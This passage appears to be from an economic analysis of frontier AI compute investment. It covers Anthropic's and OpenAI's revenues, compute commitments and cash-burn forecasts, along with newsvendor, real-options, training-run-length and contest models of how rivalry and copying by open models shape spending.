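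Anthropic's accounts support the argument that a training run's value to the firm includes part of what its successors earn. More than 80% of the company's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). Yet The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same customers were now spending about $900, after allowing for those who left. Customers stayed and moved to the newer models. An investment model that stops counting a run's returns when its product is retired will therefore predict too little investment.

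A firm keeps its customers only if its next model is good enough. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's. A firm's A depends on what its rivals release, which the firm can't know when it orders chips.

A developer also has to finish a run before better chips and algorithms make it obsolete. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the current trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, because they get more FLOP out of the same chips. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have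 to increase their chip purchases faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

### How much of the value the firm keeps

Customers may gain far more from a model than they pay for it, and businesses that never buy it may gain too. If W measures the whole value and s is the share the firm keeps, then A = s × W. With b = 0.5, the best size of a run for the firm is proportional to s², so a firm that keeps a tenth of the value would choose a run a hundredth as large as a firm that keeps all of it would. The planner in *GATE* counts all of the value, so it could invest far more than any private company would.

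Falling prices look like evidence that s is small. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Open models, which anyone can download, are on average about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that stopped improving its models would soon be competing with nearly free alternatives, and Epoch AI argues that developers have to keep improving their models or offer better services around them.

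A lower price hurts the firm only if its costs fall more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that after paying the cost of running its models for customers, Anthropic kept 12 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 85 cents a year later, while prices for a given level of performance were dropping steeply. Some of that improvement comes from the shortage of chips, which lets Anthropic keep all its machines busy with paying customers' work. If supply catches up with demand, the margin could shrink.

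Spending at Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many different models, suggests that having a slightly better model is worth a lot. In August 2026, open models processed more than half the text there, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers gave the easy work to cheap models and paid much more for the rest. This is one platform with unusually price-conscious users, so the pattern may be weaker where switching models is harder.

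A developer must also use some of the value it keeps to pay whoever sells its model. Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after paying for marketing and fees to cloud companies and other partners, compared with 85 cents before those costs.

### When current profits don't explain the budget

According to the one-firm model, spending should stay at a constant share of the value captured, but Anthropic's share fell sharply. Its gross profit (revenue minus serving costs) rose about a hundredfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $140 million to $13.9 billion. Its spending on research compute rose only fivefold, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion, so it fell from more than eight times gross profit to 43% of it.

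Timing explains much of the difference. Anthropic links the rise in its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so the budget of early 2026 reflects what managers expected in late 2024 or early 2025. They are unlikely to have planned for a hundredfold rise. A modeller should therefore use the value the firm expected when it ordered the chips. The 43% is not an estimate of b either, because most of the research it paid for will bring in revenue later.

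Paying first and earning later also means a successful developer can lose money every year. A run of the best size earns 1/b times its cost, which is twice the cost when b is 0.5. Suppose the money arrives a year later and each run costs three times as much as the last. The firm spends $1 billion in the first year. In the second it earns $2 billion and spends $3 billion, and in the third it earns $6 billion and spends $9 billion. Every run is profitable, but the firm needs further outside money each year, as it will whenever its spending grows by a factor of more than 1/b a year.

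Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both described their companies' losses in roughly these terms. Sevilla and colleagues' figures suggest that GPT-5 didn't recoup its own costs either, which is a reason to doubt Altman's account. But Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

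### Limits on outside money and chips

If investors cap the firm's budget below the best size, halving the price of chips doubles the computation and leaves spending unchanged, as a fixed spending curve assumes. A rise in demand has no effect unless investors respond by lifting the cap. Z.ai was probably close to this position in the first half of 2025, when its research compute cost nearly seven times its revenue.

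Even without a fixed cap, outside money makes a run more expensive. If investors want a 25% return over the time between paying for a run and earning from it, each unit of computation effectively costs 1.25p. With b = 0.5, the firm then chooses a run that is 36% smaller.

Mowshowitz counts $141 billion that Anthropic had raised before it sold shares to the public, of which $131 billion was still on hand. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. The cash on hand would cover about 15 months of that. Anthropic can afford these deals only if its revenue keeps growing or investors put in more money.

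Some of those investors have other reasons to pay. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. They can recover part of their investment as revenue from chips and data centres, so they may accept a lower return than an outsider would. These links also make funding fragile. Hürriyet Daily News cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund that disappointing AI profits could bring down share prices, make debts harder to repay and wipe out revenue that suppliers expect. A developer would then face both a smaller A and a tighter limit on finance, and would cut its spending by more than the one-firm formula predicts.

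Cunningham and colleagues model the opposite case, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute. They also name capital, power and the growth of the wider economy as factors that could slow the growth of compute.

A small buyer can order more chips without changing the price p. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers have so far used only a minority of the world's AI compute. Their use has grown faster than total supply partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Within a few years that share may be too large to grow much further, and supply can't easily grow faster because AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A rise in A would then push up p, and developers would pay more for about the same amount of computation.

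## Committing money before demand is known

An AI developer can't get large amounts of computing capacity at short notice. Someone has to build a data centre, connect it to a power supply and make the chips, and suppliers usually want a firm order before they start. The developer therefore has to decide how much to spend a year or more before it knows what customers will pay.

### Why capacity takes so long to arrive

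Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in 2025, estimates the wait at different levels of investment.

| What has to happen | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
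| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Larger orders take longer because they exceed what suppliers already have. A developer can rent a thousand chips within days, but usually needs a new building for several hundred thousand. Even larger orders require chip makers to add machinery, which mostly comes from ASML and takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

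Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion will take four or five years. Companies as big as OpenAI and Anthropic can't avoid the wait by renting, because the owner has to build the capacity first.

### How Anthropic decides how much to buy

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why the company has to commit to compute before it knows its revenue. Data centres take one or two years to build, so he had to decide in early 2026 how much compute Anthropic would have at the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to $1 trillion, while fivefold growth would bring it to only $250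 billion. Amodei said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue reached only $800 billion.

Amodei was fairly confident that AI would match the best human experts within a few years. He was less sure how soon that would bring in trillions of dollars, and thought it might take one year, two or possibly five. So even a company that is right about the technology can go bankrupt by ordering capacity a year too early. Anthropic bought enough capacity for strong growth, but not for another tenfold rise.

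Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If a unit of capacity costs c and earns r when a customer wants it, the seller should keep ordering until

probability that a customer wants the last unit = c / r

In a simplified example, Amodei assumes that $50 billion of compute for serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so c/r is one third. Suppose next year's revenue is equally likely to be three, five or ten times this year's $10 billion. Preparing for fivefold growth instead of threefold costs an extra $6.7 billion and has a two-thirds chance of earning an extra $20 billion, which is clearly worthwhile. Preparing for tenfold growth costs another $16.7 billion and has a one-third chance of earning another $50 billion. The expected gain from this extra spending is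 zero, and the company has a two-thirds chance of losing the whole $16.7 billion. A company that could go bankrupt should prepare only for fivefold growth, even though it thinks tenfold growth is equally likely.

Spare capacity still has some value because the company can use it for research. In Amodei's example, the company spends $100 billion on compute, uses half to serve customers and half for training, and makes a $50 billion profit. If demand is lower than expected, the company shifts chips to research and trains stronger models, but it may lose money. If demand is higher, it shifts chips from research to serving customers and profits rise, so a high profit may only mean that managers underestimated demand.

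Anthropic's first operating profit fits this account. According to Tom's Hardware, its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic also devoted a growing share of its compute to research over that period, so anyone modelling investment can't assume that demand alone determines how a company divides its compute.

Amodei's forecast was too low. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year, and one more quarter of 47% growth would raise that pace to $100 billion. That would be tenfold growth, and Amodei had said Anthropic hadn't bought enough capacity for it. The company filled some of the gap with more expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this spending at $5 billion for a single quarter, more than half of what Anthropic spent on all its compute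 in the first six months of the year.

Anthropic lost sales and paid more for compute because it underestimated demand, but it could recover from that. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that a company can forecast demand correctly and still lose sales because its suppliers deliver late. Ordering extra capacity to insure against delays increases the loss if demand is weak.

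### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic has since committed to much larger purchases. An early version of its listing documents showed at least $518 billion of computing commitments over about ten years, around 80% of which Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), the largest part was $161 billion of equipment leases related to the chip designer Broadcom. Google and Amazon were each due about $110 billion, and Microsoft $31 billion.

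Later reports give higher totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. The $900.9 billion in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. The totals probably cover different contracts, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic's commitments grew.

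The payment dates are more useful for a forecast. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It expects to owe a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. It forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, which would cover that yearly average and leave room for other costs. But its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

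### OpenAI's plans to 2030

OpenAI has changed its spending plans several times within a year. Fortune (2025) reported commitments of up to $1.4 trillion over eight years, plus nearly $100 billion for backup data-centre capacity in case demand exceeded its plans. In February 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030* reported a smaller plan that OpenAI had tied more closely to expected revenue, after investors worried that it was expanding too fast. By July, the plan had reportedly risen from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation from the same month that put the total at $856 billion.

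The apparent cut from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion partly reflects a change in the period covered. The $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year. The latest plan, $856 billion over the five years to 2030, averages $171 billion a year, which is almost back to the original level.

The table shows how OpenAI's cash flow forecasts for the same five years have changed. The first three rows come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the last two from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The two articles may define cash flow slightly differently.

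| Forecast made in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Five-year total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −8 | −20 | −11 | +12 | +41 | +14 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −17 | −35 | −47 | −8 | +38 | −69 |
| Early 2026 | −25 | −57 | −85 | −51 | +39 | −179 |
| May 2026 | | | | | | −305 |
| July 2026 | | | | | | −278 |

In little more than a year, OpenAI's forecast went from a surplus of $14 billion to a shortfall of about $300 billion. The forecast for 2030 barely changed across the first three versions. OpenAI still expected to reach the same profitable position, but it needed far more money to get there. Outside analysts came closer than OpenAI did. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the bank HSBC thought OpenAI would need at least another $207 billion, three times the shortfall in OpenAI's latest forecast at the time.

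The July forecast is very sensitive to revenue. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives expected revenue of $36 billion in 2026, $350 billion in 2030 and $840 billion over the five years. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on compute and $262 billion on everything else, which leaves the $278 billion shortfall. If revenue were 10% lower and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would rise by 30% to $362 billion. If revenue fell 20% short every year, about as much as OpenAI missed by in one recent quarter, the shortfall would be $446 billion.

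OpenAI therefore depends on investors who may change their minds. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 but expects to have spent it by 2028. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), it then sought at least $30 billion, cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts about AI spending grew, and had received $11 billion by 6 November. If it raised the full $20 billion, that and the March money would cover about half of the forecast shortfall.

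### When it pays to wait

Under the last-dollar rule, a company invests as soon as a project is worth more than it costs. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why this can be a mistake when the company can't get its money back. If it waits, it may learn that the project is worth less than it thought and avoid the loss. Investing today gives up the option to wait, so the project has to be worth at least its cost plus the value of that option.

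Suppose a data centre costs I and would be worth V if it were ready today. V changes unpredictably, with a volatility of σ a year. The company plans to invest when V first reaches some higher level V*. In the standard model, a dollar that arrives at that moment is worth (V/V*)^β today, where β is greater than 1, so the plan is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^β

A higher V* means a larger profit when the company invests, but a longer wait and a greater chance that it never does. Setting the derivative with respect to V* to zero gives the best threshold:

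V* = β/(β − 1) × I

The exponent β depends on volatility, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ, which is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. The company misses this income while it waits. β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

When r and δ are both 4%, the middle term disappears and β(β − 1) = 0.08/σ². At 20% volatility, the right-hand side is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so β = 2 and the company should wait until the project is worth 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times its cost. At 40% volatility, the right-hand side is 0.5, so β = (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.37 and the multiple is about 3.7. At that volatility, a company considering a $10 billion data centre should wait until it is worth about $37 billion.

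AI companies don't seem to be waiting for anything like that, although their revenues are very hard to predict. A likely reason is that delay costs them far more than 4% a year. An AI data centre earns most of its revenue in its first few years, and customers may go to a competitor while a company waits. If δ is 30%, an illustrative figure, the multiple at 40% volatility falls from 3.7 to 1.3. Pressure to move before rivals further lowers the value of waiting.

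Long lead times also weaken the case for waiting. A company that waits until demand is obvious may spend two years without the capacity to serve it. In *Investment Lags* (1996), Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that uncertainty can even make a company invest sooner when projects take a long time to finish and the company can abandon them partway.

Wachter and Wachter include a similar reason to build early. In their model, companies have to install capital before they know whether AI's productivity will jump. With probability p of a jump by a factor m, the best amount of capital is higher than without that chance by a factor of

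[(1 − p) + p × m^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

With the model's values of 2.7 for m and 1/3 for α, a 50% chance of a jump next year raises the optimal capital stock today by 78%, because expected productivity is higher. If companies were certain of the average outcome, they would raise their capital by 85%, so the uncertainty itself slightly reduces investment. The model lets companies sell capital freely, which removes the main reason for caution in Dixit and Pindyck's model.

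Developers can pay for flexibility instead of waiting. Anthropic's agreement for computing capacity from SpaceX could cost up to $84.5 billion, but Anthropic can cancel most of it on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The risk is that SpaceX can also end the arrangement, possibly before Anthropic's longer-term capacity is ready.

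### The longest training run worth starting

Even when demand is certain, a developer can gain by waiting because chips and algorithms keep improving. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to calculate how long a run should last. Its developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a set date. Starting later lets the developer use better chips but leaves less time for the run.

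If chips improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at time T gets an amount of computation per dollar proportional to

e^(g(T − L)) × L

Lengthening the run by a day adds a fraction 1/L to its computation. But the run then has to start a day earlier, with chips that are worse by a fraction g per unit of time. The two effects cancel when 1/L = g, so the best length is

L = 1/g

A longer run would do worse than one that started later and finished on the same date. If the developer also has to fix its algorithms at the start, the rate of algorithmic improvement adds to g. If it has to buy all its chips at once, the growth rate of its budget does too.

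The table compares the 2022 results with the same calculation at the rates used earlier: 40% a year for chips, 110% for algorithms (the threefold estimate) and 125% for spending.

| What improves while the developer waits | 2022 rates | Current rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.0 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
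| All of these, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months | 6.1 months |

Epoch AI bases its nine-month limit on chips and algorithms alone. It uses a slightly lower rate for chips, 1.35-fold a year, and gets 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It leaves out growing budgets because it thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run. That seems too lenient, since the last row of the table allows for added chips and still gives a shorter run. Chips that arrive late contribute little before the deadline, and the run can't use algorithms invented after it began.

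The loss from exceeding this limit is fairly small, though. A run 50% longer than the best length gets 9% less effective compute for the same money, and a run twice the best length gets 26% less. A developer short of chips might accept that loss, but breakdowns and uncertainty about future budgets favour shorter runs.

Lead times don't change the best length for a training run if they are the same for every start date, because each run then uses chips of the same age. But they make it harder for a developer to respond once runs stop getting longer. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, the developer would then have to increase the computing power it uses fivefold a year, up from about 3.6-fold while runs were still getting longer. It would need to order the extra chips at least a year before runs reached their maximum length.

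### Will longer lead times slow the growth of compute?

Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once when they can pay for a tenfold one, see what it earns and then decide whether to continue. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. If each expansion takes longer to build, investors wait longer for the evidence they need to approve the next one.

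Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The size of this delay depends on how quickly lead times grow. If each 2.2-fold expansion used to take a year, and each new one takes about four months longer than the last, five expansions take about ten years, which roughly matches Epoch AI's result. But the same article also describes as plausible an increase in lead times of only four months for each tenfold expansion. Five 2.2-fold expansions would then take less than seven years.

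The argument also assumes that investors wait for evidence that one expansion has succeeded before ordering the next. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead signed contracts many years ahead. OpenAI's spending on compute is on course to triple in 2026, faster than the trend that Epoch AI expected to slow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The slowdown was predicted over several years, so these figures don't refute the prediction, but they show no slowdown yet. OpenAI's smaller funding round is a better sign that investors want evidence before they commit more.

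### Power, memory and chip factories

Physical shortages could slow growth even if investors were willing to order everything at once. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that two steps were limiting chip production: advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and the manufacture of high-bandwidth memory. It still projected enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power for a network of US data centres would allow between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 40 to 4,000 times as much as Grok 4. A developer could exceed this range by paying for new power stations three to five years in advance.

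A single run could therefore become much larger before power stopped it, but the whole industry may reach a limit sooner. Amodei estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year, which would mean about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his figure of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the new capacity alone would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. *Power Couple* (Gui and Dai, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that all the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. The agency projects that this will more than double by 2030. Even three times the 2024 average would be less than half of what Amodei's trend would add in 2029.

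Gui and Dai also model a developer that chooses the size of its AI after a government has decided how much renewable power to build. If a better model's value to customers grows at least as fast as its energy needs, the developer builds the most capable AI it can and buys fossil power for whatever renewables don't cover. Expensive electricity therefore may not hold back a company whose models are very profitable, because it can outbid other users of power, though it can't get power stations built sooner.

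A teaching calculator from a Stanford course makes the stricter assumption that supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. Its default rates are 45% a year for chips, 35% for networking, 28% for memory and 15% for power, so supply grows at 15%. The course calls this a toy, and the 2.6-fold growth in compute capacity shows why a forecaster shouldn't use it directly. Supply can outgrow power because newer chips do more with each unit of power and AI can take power from other uses. An input can also grow slowly for years without limiting supply if there was plenty of it to start with.

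### Whether spending continues after expectations fall

Long contracts keep payments high for several years after a company loses confidence. Suppose a developer signs five-year contracts with equal yearly payments, and the amount it signs triples every year. If it then stops signing, most of the money it owes is on recent contracts. Its yearly payments are still 99% of their peak after one year, 97% after two and 89% after three, then fall to 67% after four and zero after five.

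Some capacity also arrives after companies stop ordering more. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments for leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as its 2031 financial year. Compute could therefore keep growing for a year or two after managers turn pessimistic, then stay level before it declines.

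Contracts don't guarantee spending, though. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depended on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or allowed someone to withdraw. Even under a binding contract, a supplier can collect only what the customer can pay. If OpenAI ran out of money, a supplier with a half-finished data centre might accept lower payments rather than look for another customer that large.

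Suppliers have often borrowed to build the capacity, and this debt can keep existing projects going but prevent new ones. UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded* reports that Oracle raised $20 billion in November 2026, about half of it by borrowing, to finish paying for its OpenAI project. Oracle now has the money to continue and needs OpenAI's payments to repay its lenders, so it has good reason to finish the work even if the outlook worsens. But lenders who became worried about OpenAI could refuse to finance the next data centre.

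Weak demand might increase training for a while. A developer that can't cancel its contracts or resell its capacity has spare chips, which it can use for research at little extra cost, as in Amodei's example. The effect would last only as long as the developer could pay its bills and the chips stayed competitive. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value each year, which would leave chips with only about 37% of their value after three years.

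## How rivals change what a firm will spend

A firm with rivals has two reasons to pay for a larger training run. Customers will pay more for a better model, as in the one-firm case, and the better model may also win customers who would otherwise choose a competitor. The second reason can justify a lot of spending even if the total market barely grows.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Economists usually start from a model by Gordon Tullock, published in 1980. In its simplest form, n firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

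V × x/(x + Y) − x

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². By the last-dollar rule, the firm stops where V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all the firms are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

spending per firm = V(n − 1)/n²

total spending = V(n − 1)/n

The table applies this to a prize of $100 billion.

| Firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
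|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $22 billion | $67 billion | $11 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion |

Each new rival makes the others spend a little less, but total spending still rises. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure of about $730 billion in 2026. If they were four equal firms in such a contest, their combined spending would be three quarters of the prize, V, so rivalry alone could explain that year's budgets only if about $970 billion of profit were at stake. This figure is not an estimate of V, because the firms also build to serve customers they already have.

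The formula assumes that a firm doubles its odds against a rival by doubling its spending. If doubling its odds instead takes 2^γ times the spending, total spending falls to 1/γ of the amount above (*How Wasteful is Signaling?*, 2026). With γ = 2, five firms spend 40% of the prize instead of 80%. AI spending is probably closer to this case, because returns to computation diminish. At the other extreme, *Search Contests* (2026) analyses firms that can keep paying for new attempts and enter only their best one, and finds that together they spend as much as the prize is worth. The paper also warns that AI developers don't quite fit this model, because their prize grows with the quality of the design and several of them can profit at once.

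### Shared markets, leads and losses

Sharing a market doesn't by itself reduce what firms spend. A firm with a 20% chance of winning a $100 billion market expects the same revenue as a firm with a certain 20% of it, so if market shares follow spending, both spend the same. Spending falls only when customers respond less to who has the best model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) assumes that smarter models win larger shares but never the whole market, because preferences differ, and uses one parameter to set how much customers care about intelligence. If half the customers would stay with their supplier whatever happened, firms would compete for only half the revenue and spend half as much.

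A large lead also reduces spending. Suppose each dollar the leader spends counts as much as *a* dollars from its only rival, perhaps because the leader has better researchers. Each firm then spends *aV*/(1 + *a*)², where *V* is the value of the prize. When the firms are level, *a* is 1 and each spends 25% of the prize. When *a* is 4, the leader has an 80% chance of winning and each spends only 16%. The follower's extra dollars hardly improve its odds, and the leader doesn't need to spend as much to stay in front.

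Fear of falling behind has the opposite effect. If every loser suffers a loss L, winning is worth V + L more than losing, and each firm spends (V + L)(n − 1)/n². With two firms, a prize of $100 billion and a loss of $40 billion, each firm spends $35 billion and can expect to end up $5 billion worse off than if the contest had never started. But neither gains by dropping out, because it would then lose $40 billion for certain. In general, all the firms expect to lose money once L exceeds V/(n² − 1), which is a third of the prize with two firms and a twenty-fourth with five.

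Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* puts the cloud business at $250 billion a year and argues that the companies that own it can't risk waiting to see how AI develops. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) calls their capital expenditure "partly defensive", since a company that stops investing may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. The investment can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

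### What the patent-race models add

The contest model leaves out time. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model of a patent race, each firm pays for its research at the start, and a larger budget brings an earlier discovery on average. When more firms enter, each has a smaller chance of being first and spends less, though the discovery comes sooner. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay as they go and stop when someone wins. With more rivals, the race ends sooner and a high rate of spending costs less in total, so each firm spends at a higher rate.

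So the effect of another competitor depends on whether firms commit their money at the start or pay as they go. AI developers' long computing contracts resemble the upfront payment in Loury's model, while salaries and short-term rentals are closer to the ongoing payments in Lee and Wilde's. As developers commit further ahead, a new rival should become less likely to make each of them spend more.

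In both models a firm chooses its investment once. Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in work from 1985 and 1987, instead let firms watch each other's progress through several stages. In their models, firms compete hardest when they are level, and a firm that falls behind may cut back or give up, which lets the leader relax. In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found a related pattern among British firms. According to AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026), innovation rose with competition, peaked when firms were level, and then fell.

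AI developers rarely seem to gain a decisive lead. OpenAI's GPT-5 arguably lost the lead within about three months, and Anthropic's revenue went from far below OpenAI's to above it in little more than a year. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies a market like this, in which technology and tastes keep changing and a dominant firm can't eliminate its opponent for good. The two firms' combined spending can equal the full value of the prize, which a simple contest model would predict only with a very large number of firms.

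### Committing before a rival does

A firm may also invest early to gain a position that later entrants can't easily take from it, which economists call pre-emption. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that subsidised capital lets large AI companies and their partners price aggressively while business customers are choosing suppliers. Those customers may then stay even if better products appear. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains how customers can have a reason to stay even when two models are equally capable. A business that has written prompts, safeguards and automated workflows for one model would have to adapt them for another, so the model it already uses works better for it.

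If early customers do stay, waiting for better information about demand is worth less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case, a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work. In this race, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hurt everyone. For some values of the model's parameters, firms invest as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A rule that made the winner share enough of the prize would remove this effect.

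That result depends on a nearly winner-take-all market, and the AI market isn't one yet. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 when its models compared badly with OpenAI's, so at least some customers can switch providers quickly. Building capacity early is a less effective way to shut out rivals if a few weak months can undo its effect.

### What followers can copy

Followers also copy new models, which is the main reason to expect rivalry to reduce investment. If they can match a new model cheaply within months, the firm that paid for the original has little time to earn its money back.

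Estimates of that time differ. The average lag of four months for open models covers the period since January 2026 and comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Epoch AI's older estimate was three months. Its *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for some skills, with 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

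The range matters because a shorter lead cuts the best budget more than proportionally, as in the one-firm model.

Data on training runs suggest that catching up is cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its open model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model scores 148.2 on the index, about the same as xAI's Grok 4 (147.4), which came out six and a half months earlier and took about 86 times as much computation. At xAI's cost per FLOP, Kimi K2.5's final training run would have cost around $6 million, compared with $500 million for Grok 4. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that would account for less than a twofold saving over that time.

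The comparison with Grok 4 may be unusually favourable to Kimi K2.5, though. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than either, at 150, using an estimated 11 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI marks its figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. The cost of a final run also excludes the cost of experiments, and a test score may exaggerate how useful a model is at work.

Some of the saving presumably comes from knowing what has already worked. But followers narrow the gap only through methods that help them more than they help the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a tenfold difference in computing power remains tenfold when both sides benefit equally from a better algorithm.

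Cheap copying can increase investment, because a developer decides how much to spend on a new model by comparing what it would earn with and without it. Suppose its present model would earn $10 billion next year and a new one would earn $14 billion. The developer would pay up to $4 billion for the new model. If open models eliminated the old model's earnings and cut the new one's to $7 billion, the developer would be worse off but would pay up to $7 billion for the new model. Copying lowers investment when followers also catch up with the new model before it has earned much.

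So far the market looks more like the case where investment holds up. When DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its open model R1 in January 2025, many investors feared that demand for expensive chips would collapse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that use of open and closed models both grew afterwards and that demand for computation did not fall. Users kept paying several times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, reached the frontier, but Moonshot priced it accordingly, and it offered no clear saving after accounting for its speed and token use.

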